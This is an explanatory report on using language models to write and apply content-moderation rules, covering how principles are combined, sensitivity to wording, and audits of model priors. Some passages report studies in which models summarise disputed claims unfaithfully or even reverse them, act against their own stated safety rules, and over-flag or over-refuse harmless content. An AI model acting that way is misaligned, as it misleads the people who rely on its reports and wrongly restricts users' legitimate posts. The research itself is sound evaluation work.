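o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + ε

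and calculate R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. They also fit a version with squared and multiplied scores and keep the higher R². *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.10, a model's own criterion scores leave 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Unstated criteria could account for the rest, but so could inconsistent scoring.

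### How differently models read the same principle

A majority vote is easy to follow, but a model still has to decide whether each principle applies to a pair of responses and which response it favours. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of their six models and had all six models apply them. On average, two models agreed on whether a principle applied 83% of the time. When both applied it, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, or 73% for principles from the improved pipeline described below.

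When the same model applied the same principles again, it agreed with its earlier votes 81% of the time. Switching models therefore added only about eight percentage points of disagreement to the 19 or 20 seen when a model repeated its own votes.

The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, average agreement between models rises to about 75%. DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o agreed 80% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The prompt probably also created some disagreement, because it told models to abstain only if a principle could not apply, so they had to choose a side even when two responses followed it about equally well.

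### Refining the principles with ICAI+

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles themselves. Their version of the pipeline, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and discards it early if its coverage or accuracy is too low. If its accuracy is only slightly better than chance, typically between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ shows the rule writer pairs the principle got right and wrong and asks for a more precise version. ERGO uses correct and incorrect decisions in much the same way but revises the whole prompt.

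Many of the resulting principles contain their own exceptions. For example, one favours "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". Because the wording already resolves this possible conflict, there is less to resolve when the principles are combined.

With ICAI+, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, and its agreement with the language model rose from 73% to 78%. The language model's accuracy rose by only one point, to 65.5%. A platform could therefore replace the language model's final judgement with a count of votes and lose about one point of accuracy. However, each agreement figure is uncertain by about four points, and the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

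ICAI+ often raised the principles' coverage and accuracy considerably, but the language model's final score barely changed. Overlap between principles is one likely reason. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a list together with the model that applies its principles and the step that combines them. By this reasoning, a platform that changes its classifying model needs to test its guidelines again, even if their wording is the same.

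### A news report that quotes a slur

The combination step can decide the outcome, as an invented moderation case shows. A local newspaper posts a report about a councillor suspended for using a slur against a Roma family, and it prints the slur in full. Three principles in the guidelines apply.

| Principle | Vote |
|---|---|
| 1. Flag posts that contain a slur. | Harmful |
| 2. Flag posts that repeat an insult against a protected group. | Harmful |
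| 3. Do not flag slurs quoted in news reporting. | Harmless |

A majority vote flags the report by two votes to one. A rule that puts exceptions first leaves it up, because principle 3 is an exception. A priority vote depends on past accuracy, so it flags the report if principle 1 was right on 90% of the training posts it applied to and principle 3 on 85%. A language model could reach either decision, and nothing in the three principles would show that it was wrong.

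The majority vote also depends on how many times the list states the same idea. Principles 1 and 2 overlap so much that a pipeline might merge them, which would leave one vote on each side. The platform's policy would be the same, but the outcome would depend on how the program breaks ties.

Adding this sentence would settle the matter: "If principle 3 applies, do not flag the post, regardless of the other principles." But the exception might then also protect a post that shares the report with the comment "He only said what we all think". The platform would have to decide whether the exception still applies when the person sharing the quotation endorses it.

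A reconstruction score would barely reflect this difference. If ten of 1,000 test posts are news reports quoting slurs and the two procedures differ only on those ten, they would agree on 99% of the posts, and their accuracies could differ by at most one percentage point. The platform would learn more from reading the ten posts than from either percentage.

### What carries over from response pairs to harm labels

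The main conclusion from the studies of response pairs should hold for moderation, because a list of prohibitions and exceptions also needs a rule for resolving conflicts. The figures of 73% and 81% do not apply to moderation, because most posts are harmless, whereas each response in a pair has about an even chance of being the preferred one. Suppose two combination steps each flag 100 of 1,000 posts, but only 50 of the same ones. They agree on 90% of all posts, but on only a third of the 150 posts that at least one of them flagged. A moderation study would therefore need to report agreement on flagged posts separately, along with precision and recall.

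Abstentions also work differently in moderation. When principles are used to compare two chatbot responses, each principle can favour either response, and one that does not apply has no effect. Most moderation principles can only vote to flag a post, and if none applies, the post normally stays up. Adding prohibitions without exceptions therefore makes a majority vote more likely to flag posts, so a simple majority vote is probably a worse choice for moderation than for comparing responses.

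Because harm labels also depend on a threshold, two models may agree that one comment is ruder than another but disagree on whether either is rude enough to remove. A test on pairs cannot detect this disagreement, so models could agree less on harm labels than the pair studies suggest, at least on borderline content.

### Accurate predictions without the labelers' reasons

The two invented lists for the cooking forum fitted the same labels, and Clifford and colleagues found a similar case with real choices. On PRISM, two lists matched almost the same share of test choices, 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's model wrote one, which favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern or consider personal relationships. GPT-4o mini wrote the other, with principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. The scores give no reason to prefer either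 list as a description of what people wanted. The researchers picked this example because the scores were close, so it does not show how common such cases are.

A pattern can also predict choices for a reason that has little to do with its content. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to find recurring differences between responses and a language model to describe them. In one dataset, a response that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. A rule writer could turn this into "reject responses that promote sustainability", which would reproduce many of the choices. However, three quarters of the people making the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they rejected these responses because sustainability had nothing to do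 with the users' questions.

Harm labels carry the same risk when one topic is common among the harmful examples, as football was in the earlier example.

Movva and colleagues checked some of their patterns against explanations that people had written for their choices. For each of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four patterns found in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random patterns that were not present in the pair. The patterns therefore captured some of the reasons people gave, but the high rate for random patterns suggests that some of the matches were loose.

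A list can also leave out a preference that matters for safety. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals and often chose a harmful answer over a correct refusal. When they ran Findeis and colleagues' pipeline on the same data, none of its ten leading principles revealed this preference. Several described general qualities, such as creativity and clarity.

A low reconstruction score is also ambiguous, because people may apply a convention that the written rules do not mention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models' scores with those of human raters who used the same written criteria. The models came closest to the raters when a criterion described something visible in the text, and did worse when its meaning depended on background knowledge, such as the usual standard of essays by language learners. The models may have read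 the criteria too literally, shared a bias from training or been reluctant to give top marks, and the results could not distinguish these explanations. A moderation team with a low score would face similar uncertainty, and rewriting the rules would help only if a missing convention was the cause.

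## Measurements of how wording changes what gets flagged

When a team adds a principle to its guidelines, it usually tests the old and new versions on the same labelled posts and credits the principle with any improvement. The new text may have made the model flag fewer posts of every kind, or it may have changed which posts the model flags. Some of the change may also come from the phrasing, and the team could have achieved that part by rewording the old guidelines.

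### A new rule tested on 1,000 posts

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful. Under the old guidelines, a model flags 90 harmful posts and 180 harmless ones. After the team adds a rule, the model flags 82 harmful posts and 60 harmless ones.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 180 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Precision | 90 / 270 = 0.33 | 82 / 142 = 0.58 |
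| Recall | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | (90 + 720) / 1,000 = 81.0% | (82 + 840) / 1,000 = 92.2% |

Accuracy rises by 11.2 points because the model wrongly flags 120 fewer posts and misses only eight more harmful ones (18 instead of 10). If the platform considers one missed post worse than 15 wrongly flagged ones, the new guidelines are worse than the old ones.

The accuracy figures also don't show how many decisions changed. If the rule only removed flags, 128 posts changed status. But the model may also have started flagging some posts it used to leave up, and as many as 268 posts could have changed status without altering the totals. The team has to compare the decisions post by post to get the actual number.

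Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use, separates how much a model flags from how well it tells harmful posts from harmless ones. It treats the model as giving each post a harm score and flagging every post above a cutoff. If H is the share of harmful posts that the model flags and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a higher c means that it flags less of everything. In the example, d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.42 and c from −0.22 to 0.29, so the rule did both.

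Under the same model, with d′ still at 2.12 and a cutoff high enough to flag only 142 posts, the old guidelines would have caught about 75 harmful posts and wrongly flagged 67, for an accuracy of 90.8%. By this estimate, flagging fewer posts accounts for almost ten points of the improvement, and choosing posts better accounts for about 1.4.

### Clearer instructions and added definitions

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used these measures to study when chatbots refuse requests. Refusing requests involves the same two kinds of error as moderating posts, though the tasks differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models instructions at three levels of clarity. The vague instructions only named a priority, such as safety. The explicit ones also stated when to apply it, and the most detailed ones added a default for uncertain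 cases.

Average c fell from 0.51 with the vague instructions to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, so the models refused more often. Average d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model with these average values would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to about 80%, and from 4.6% of safe ones to 5.8%.

These results depend on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which did most of the classifying. The final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 responses. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each. In content moderation, extra detail could just as well reduce flagging. Cisco's instruction to flag only unambiguous cases should have that effect.

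In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) came closer to testing a single added principle. They built definitions of hate speech from standard parts, such as a list of protected characteristics or a sentence about implicit hate, and kept the rest of the wording identical. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced false negatives and sometimes mainly reduced false positives, and the effect differed between models. The three models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Each part had only one wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mentioning implicit hate from the effect of the particular sentence used to mention it.

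### Six versions of a playlist policy

Palla and colleagues tried to change the wording without changing the policy. They used 2,115 requests for playlists, written by users of a music platform and labelled by moderators. The reported results cover six labels: not violating, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a description of each category, and it chose one label for each request.

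The researchers compared the original policy text with five rewritten versions: one with different punctuation, one with bullet points and sections, one shorter, one longer, and one in simple language meant for human annotators. They ran each version five times and averaged the results.

The model was most accurate with the version of the policy that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the long version. Accuracy also varied with whether the policy was in plain text or a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON). The version with changed punctuation and the shorter version had almost the same accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but the model labelled some requests differently under the two.

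In a separate test, the researchers added facts and examples to the policy in stages. Average accuracy improved, though unevenly across categories. The long version, by contrast, did badly because it used more words to say the same thing, so length and detail seem to have opposite effects.

Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but even the most capable model tested was about five points more accurate on hate with the annotators' version than with the bullet points. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same with both.

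Some of that gap may come from a difference in meaning. The bulleted version protects further characteristics only if they are "linked with systemic discrimination or marginalization", while the annotators' version protects "other similar traits", which is arguably broader. Accuracy on hate also doesn't measure whether the model mislabelled harmless requests as hateful more often.

### Safety-Flag and errors that change direction

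*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses a benchmark of about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. It separately reports the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that a model flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag.

Two of the models had almost the same accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Qwen2.5 32B was 86.4% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%. GPT-5.4 mini was 85.6% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%.

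Hu then tested four models on three of the datasets with a reworded instruction and, separately, with the answer letters swapped. Normally, a model answered A to flag an item and B to leave it, and the swap reversed this. Neither change was supposed to affect the policy. The table gives some of the results as false-alarm rate / miss rate, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Original prompt | Reworded instruction | Swapped letters |
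|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97 / 0 | 49 / 1 | 33 / 3 |
| OLMo 2 7B, XSTest | 9 / 16 | 14 / 4 | 5 / 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 3 / 80 | 6 / 50 | 73 / 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 17 / 24 | 31 / 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26 / 6 | 30 / 6 | 4 / 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 30 / 7 | 6 / 30 |

Rewording the instruction left the error direction unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was OLMo on XSTest, a set of requests that includes harmless ones that look dangerous. Error rates can still change a lot when the direction does not. On XSTest, rewording halved Llama's false-alarm rate and raised its accuracy from about 52% to 75%. A team that had added a rule in the same edit would have wrongly credited the rule with that gain.

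Swapping the letters reversed the error direction in four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. Gemma tended to choose A and OLMo tended to choose B, whatever the letters meant. On Ethics, which asks whether described actions are wrong, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to flagging 73% of the harmless ones. The fourth model, Qwen2.5 7B, kept the same error direction throughout. This bias toward one letter only matters for systems that ask for a letter.

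All four models are small and date from 2024. Hu did not include GPT-5.4 mini in the wording tests.

### Results on newer models

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested newer models with stricter controls. The models read records of what AI agents had done and classified them as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Another model rewrote the policy, for example by changing the sentence structure or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, default and three other aspects of its meaning.

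The researchers also ran the identical prompt three times, because models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable. They then calculated

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun.

For comparison, they replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

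| Model | Changed on identical rerun | Excess after equivalent rewrites (points) | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

After each type of equivalent rewrite, 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts changed. The reruns showed that most of this was ordinary randomness rather than sensitivity to wording, and the remaining 1.1 points were not statistically significant.

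Moving the exceptions to the front had an excess effect of 6.4 points for Claude Haiku, 6.6 for Gemini and 9.1 for DeepSeek. Moderation guidelines often contain many exceptions, so a team that gathers them in a separate section could change decisions without meaning to change the policy.

The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those changes were from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that models respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Weng and colleagues also criticise GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model they tested, because 31% of the verdicts it changed after equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. But its verdicts changed no more often after a rewrite than on an identical rerun, so these changes were probably random.

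Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found larger effects when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged chatbot responses using 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Among prompts with the same structure and framing, changing the phrasing shifted the share judged harmful by up to 20 percentage points. One of the three phrasings usually produced the highest rate, which suggests that it mainly made the model stricter. Without human labels, Zhang could not tell whether the stricter verdicts were more accurate.

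Nobody certified Zhang's prompts as equivalent, as Weng and colleagues did with theirs, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. In Zhang's study, verdicts on copyright varied by almost 40 points between prompts, while those on harassment did not vary. However, the model judged none of the harassment responses harmful under any prompt, so they probably included no borderline cases where the wording could have changed the verdict.

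A model could also pass a paraphrase test by ignoring the guidelines. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this by reversing the criteria for grading answers to health questions. Every verdict should have reversed too, but only 17% did for answers written by Gemma and 32% for answers written by LLaMA. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria and may have made mistakes. Still, Chance and Chang similarly found that definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' justifications more than their decisions. A team should therefore also check that a deliberate change to the policy changes the right decisions.

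### Apologies, "you" and other surface features

The wording of the content can also influence a verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two chatbot responses was safer. In one test, both responses contained the same text, such as tweets promoting a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails, but one first apologized for being unable to answer. The correct verdict was a tie.

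When comparing versions of a response with and without an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the one with the apology safer, with a net preference of 97%. Claude 3 Haiku's net preference was 67%, while Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49%. The effect was smaller when the models compared responses from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the responses changed it by up to 29 points.

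The larger models agreed with human raters more often, but they were not consistently less sensitive to these features. A panel of three models with opposing biases did better than most individual models, although apologies and order still influenced it. All 11 models are now old. Moderation also normally involves judging one post at a time, so the effect of order doesn't apply directly.

Newer models have similar weaknesses when they judge single comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled. Among comments that the workers considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with at least four such words. An individual worker flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. The model flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same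 sentence with "they" instead of "you".

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, while the workers flagged only 7.6%, so part of the problem was that Haiku flagged too many. Yue and Vance therefore also changed the cutoff for each of seven models so that it flagged only as many comments as the workers had. All seven still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none, so the bias also affected which comments the models flagged.

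A rule against personal attacks could easily strengthen this bias. If its wording emphasises comments addressed to another user, the model might flag more attacks but also many friendly replies. Testers can detect this by measuring false positives separately for comments that contain "you".

### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

To find out what a new principle contributes, a team needs a paraphrase control. It writes several versions of both the old and the new guidelines, has people check that each version keeps the original meaning, and runs every version on the same posts. Suppose the team in the first example writes five versions of each. The counts below show how many harmless posts the model flags.

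| | Original wording | Four paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new rule | 180 | 150, 130, 95, 70 | 125 |
| With the new rule | 60 | 85, 80, 75, 50 | 70 |

In the original comparison, adding the rule removed 120 false positives, but the difference is only 55 when averaged across wordings. The old guidelines happened to be worded unusually badly, and one paraphrase of them produced as few false positives as the average version with the rule. The team should also compare average recall, since the rule may have caused more or fewer than eight of the missed posts.

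As a control on the Ethos dataset, Pryzant and colleagues tested prompts that a model had only paraphrased, and these scored within one point of ProTeGi's revised prompts. ERGO's hate speech rules for the same dataset need the same control, because ERGO rewrites the whole prompt whenever it adds a rule.

Adding an irrelevant sentence to the old guidelines also provides a useful placebo. When Weng and colleagues inserted version numbers and notes about review committees into a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. A new rule should have a clearly larger effect than the placebo, and mostly change decisions on posts the rule covers.

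These controls multiply the number of test runs. Ten versions, each run three times on 1,000 posts, require 30,000 decisions. A team that cannot do this for every edit could reserve it for changes to important rules and at least rerun the old guidelines to see how many decisions change by chance. Palla and colleagues also recommend logging every change to a prompt's wording and format, with the reason for it. A team could then trace a sudden rise in false positives to, for example, the day someone moved the exceptions to the top.

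## Audits of whose judgement the rules express

A new principle can reflect the rule writer's view of harm instead of the labelers', even if it changes decisions however the guidelines are worded. Researchers have tried to determine whose view a rule reflects by deleting rules, moving definitions and fitting simple models to individual labelers. Most of these audits test one step of the process, not a complete list of principles that a model wrote from labels.

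### Three ways the model's prior can enter

The prior has the most influence when several rules fit the labels. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the plausibility of a rule once the labels are known:

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(labels | rule) × P(rule).

Here P(rule) is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand, and P(labels | rule) is the probability of these labels if the labelers followed the rule. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but it shows what the labels can settle. The two lists for the cooking forum fitted all eight labels equally well, so P(labels | rule) cancels out:

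P(List A | labels) / P(List B | labels) = P(List A) / P(List B).

The rule writer's choice between those lists therefore rests on its prior alone.

A rule writer can also treat labels that conflict with its own judgement as mistakes. Suppose a forum's labelers leave up three posts in which members use a slur for their own group affectionately. A rule with an exception for such posts fits all the labels, while a blanket ban on the slur fits only if the labelers made three mistakes. If labelers err at random with probability ε, the labels are (ε / (1 − ε))³ times as probable under the ban as under the rule with the exception. That is 1/729 for an error rate of 10% and about 1/13 for an error rate of 30%. A model that initially treats the ban as 50 times as probable as the rule with the exception should give up the ban if it assumes a 10% error rate, but keep it if it assumes 30%. The choice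 of rule therefore depends on the assumed error rate, and three labels provide little evidence about that rate.

The prior affects the results again when the classifying model fills gaps in the finished list of rules. For example, "Remove hateful language" doesn't specify whether a slur used affectionately is hateful. That depends on how the model classifies it, which the list doesn't record.

### When a prior corrects careless labels

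The same arithmetic favours the model's prior when labelers really are careless. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used that prior to find errors in datasets of emotions and moral judgements. They placed a text and its label among the demonstrations in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model could copy the label from the prompt, so a different answer meant that its prior conflicted strongly with that label. When this happened, they replaced the label with the model's answer.

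In a test of the method, some texts carried random labels. Larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, copied far fewer of these than of the genuine labels, and their answers were closer to the genuine labels than to the random ones they were shown. Small classifiers also performed better after training on the corrected data. The method rejected majority labels more often than individual annotators' labels, so it does not simply reject unusual opinions. One dataset of reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs has separate sets of labels for authors inside and outside the community. The models could infer from a few examples which set applied.

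Chochlakis and colleagues call a label reasonable if someone who would choose a different one can still accept reasoning that leads to it. They warn that checking labels against a model's ordinary predictions would treat every different perspective as an error. Their own method is less strict, but it still relies on the model to recognise the reasoning, so labels that follow an unfamiliar convention may be mistaken for careless ones. That risk also applied to the 162 disputed items in Cui and colleagues' study. Sending rejected labels to a person, instead of replacing them automatically, would keep much of the method's benefit.

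Written rules also let people see a biased prior and object to it. If a rule writer bans the slur in the guidelines, a community member can point to the ban and the platform can delete it. This defence covers only what the text states, so it is weaker where the classifying model supplies the criterion.

### Deleting a rule or moving a definition

One way to test what judgement a classifying model adds to its written rules is to delete a rule and see whether the model still enforces it. *LPG* (2026), a study of models that check content against a written policy, took unsafe samples and removed only the rules that each one violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed to that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for this work, did so in 36%.

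The prior is one possible explanation. Another is that DynaGuard applied one of the remaining rules too broadly, to content that some rule would normally prohibit. When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three systems defaulted to "safe" and F1 fell below 6%, so DynaGuard's flags on these samples depended on the prompt. Under either explanation, a platform that deletes a single rule may not stop the model from applying it.

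In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models three sets of category definitions for political texts, but moved each definition to a different label instead of deleting it. The definition of a march, for example, might appear under "rally", and a model that follows the definitions should then label a march "rally". The table shows the answers of Mistral-7B, a small model, averaged over ten rearrangements.

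| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Fine-tuning on human labels raised the share of answers that matched the original labels by 5 to 29 points across two models and three datasets. The share that followed the moved definitions rose reliably in only one of the six combinations, by two points. Ordinary accuracy also improved, so a platform could fine-tune its classifying model and see better scores without the model following its guidelines any more closely.

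This is a severe test, since a person might also hesitate to call a march a rally. Policy changes usually move a category's boundary without changing its name, and Mishra and colleagues note that they did not test new boundaries. The models are also small. They followed the moved definitions much more often when given demonstrations with matching labels, which suggests that a team revising its policy should relabel its examples at the same time.

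An earlier study, *Codebook LLMs* (2024), has a test that suits moderation exceptions better. It varies whether a document contains a trigger and whether the written instructions contain an exclusion for that trigger. The model should reject the category only when both are present, and it must answer correctly in all four combinations to pass. The models tested did poorly. A moderation team could run the same test by varying whether a post quotes a slur and whether the guidelines exempt quotation.

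A model's prior is probably hardest to displace on familiar subjects such as hate speech. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), which included the hate speech dataset HateXplain, suggests that models depend more on supplied definitions in specialised fields that they met less often in training.

### Policies, verdicts and community judgement on reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs compares models with people whose judgement the models might well lack. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each of the 300 posts. The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

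κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators' majority agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the three slurs together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate with a kappa of 0. Only two systems beat that accuracy, GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, and both needed definitions in the prompt to do it.

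Some verdicts also departed from the system's own policy. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Affectionate use within a community does neither, yet the model flagged much of it as hate and put reclaimed and derogatory posts in largely the same categories. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and the audit could include it only by counting "harmful request" as "derogatory".

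With definitions added, most of the verdicts that Gemma 2 changed became correct, but most of those that Llama 3 and WildChat changed became wrong. When ShieldGemma received a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in its violation scores, not to a better ability to tell reclaimed from derogatory use. But its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the sentence may have helped a little with telling them apart.

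The definitions changed how the models justified their labels. For example, the word "reclamatory" appeared only in the prompt with definitions, and for all three slurs it became one of the two most distinctive words in the models' reasons for calling a post derogatory.

The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community. The prompt with definitions included this assumption but the basic prompt did not, which makes the two hard to compare. Some of the disagreement under the basic prompt may have arisen because the model was answering a different question, and improvements under the longer prompt may come from the assumption rather than the definitions. On a real platform, the author's membership is often unknown, so a rule that depends on it gives the classifying model one more thing to guess.

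### The rules that models state for themselves

A natural way to learn a model's prior is to ask for it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies for 45 kinds of request. Five questions covered the default response, the conditions for refusing or complying, the effect of framing and a one-sentence statement of the policy. Another model then classified each policy as absolute (no exceptions), conditional (named exceptions) or adaptive (also dependent on how the user frames the request). Mittal also gave the four models actual requests in separate conversations and calculated how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

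| Model | Most common type of stated rule | Behaviour that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Adaptive (71% of categories) | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Absolute (76%) | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Absolute (80%) | 24.5% |
| o4-mini | Absolute (44%) | 80.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule, for example, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when a user asked for one. o4-mini's behaviour matched its stated rules most often, but it gave no usable rule for 29% of categories, sometimes because it refused to describe its policy.

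All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. Missing answers from o4-mini lower that figure, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also agreed on only 31% of categories. Models from different companies may therefore start from quite different stated standards when they write rules.

The low consistency scores partly reflect the test's design. Asking for a "safety policy" on religious proselytising implies that the model ought to have one, which may invite stricter answers. Most of the harmful requests were rewordings in dialect, misspelled text or other languages. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of the rewordings, so its score reflects both how well it recognises harmful requests in unusual phrasing and whether it keeps to its rule. DeepSeek-V3.1, which classified the stated policies, was one of the audited models, although the paper describes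 it as external to them. GPT-4o repeated the classification and agreed in 86.7% of cases.

The audit tested refusals, and a model may be more consistent when it classifies other people's posts. But the standards a model states when asked may still differ from the ones it applies, so a team that wants to know the prior should also look at the model's unaided verdicts.

### Summaries of claims that a model disputes

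Writing principles from labels is a kind of reporting, because the model has to state what the labelers decided whether or not it agrees. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of reporting by having models summarise 940 pairs of documents, written to differ only in their main claim. One version made a claim that models accept and the other a claim that models dispute, for instance about vaccines or social groups. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

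Every model was less faithful to the disputed version. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across 22 models and training stages, and larger models within a family tended to have larger gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting 66.7% of the disputed claims faithfully. Some models changed the meaning without any sign that they had. On safety topics, one version of Tulu 3 70B stated the opposite of the source in 46.9% of its summaries of disputed documents.

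To find out whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety data. They measured each version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and again after preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

| Training stage | Overall gap with safety data | Overall gap without it | Gain in faithfulness on safety topics without it |
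|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.7 points | 8.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Preference training | 21.8 points | 20.2 points | 7.5 points |

Safety data made the model less faithful on safety topics. But removing this data left more than nine tenths of the overall gap after preference training, so most of the gap had other causes. On factual and mathematical claims, removing the safety data made the model slightly less faithful.

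These results apply to rule writing only by analogy, since labels, unlike documents, don't contain explicit claims. If the analogy holds, the danger depends on the subject, because the gap was close to zero on political, historical and moral questions where models have no confident belief. A model writing rules might describe a forum's unusual standard of politeness accurately but soften or drop labels that seem to permit medical misinformation or prejudice.

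Explicitly instructing models to report faithfully improved their faithfulness to disputed claims by a median of 8.8 points, but five of the 15 models tested got worse. Before the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported the claim and added a disclaimer, but the instruction forbade disclaimers. A prompt for a rule writer could avoid this by asking the model to list what the labels imply and, separately, its own objections.

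### Learning rules about shapes and colours

Nobody knows the true rule behind most moderation labels, so researchers can check a model's induction more strictly on artificial tasks. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task from psychology in which an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", applies to only some of the objects in a set that vary in size, colour and shape. GPT-4 saw sets of labelled objects, stated the rule it had inferred and labelled the next set. The researchers compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model that searches over combinations of logical terms and scores them by the formula given earlier.

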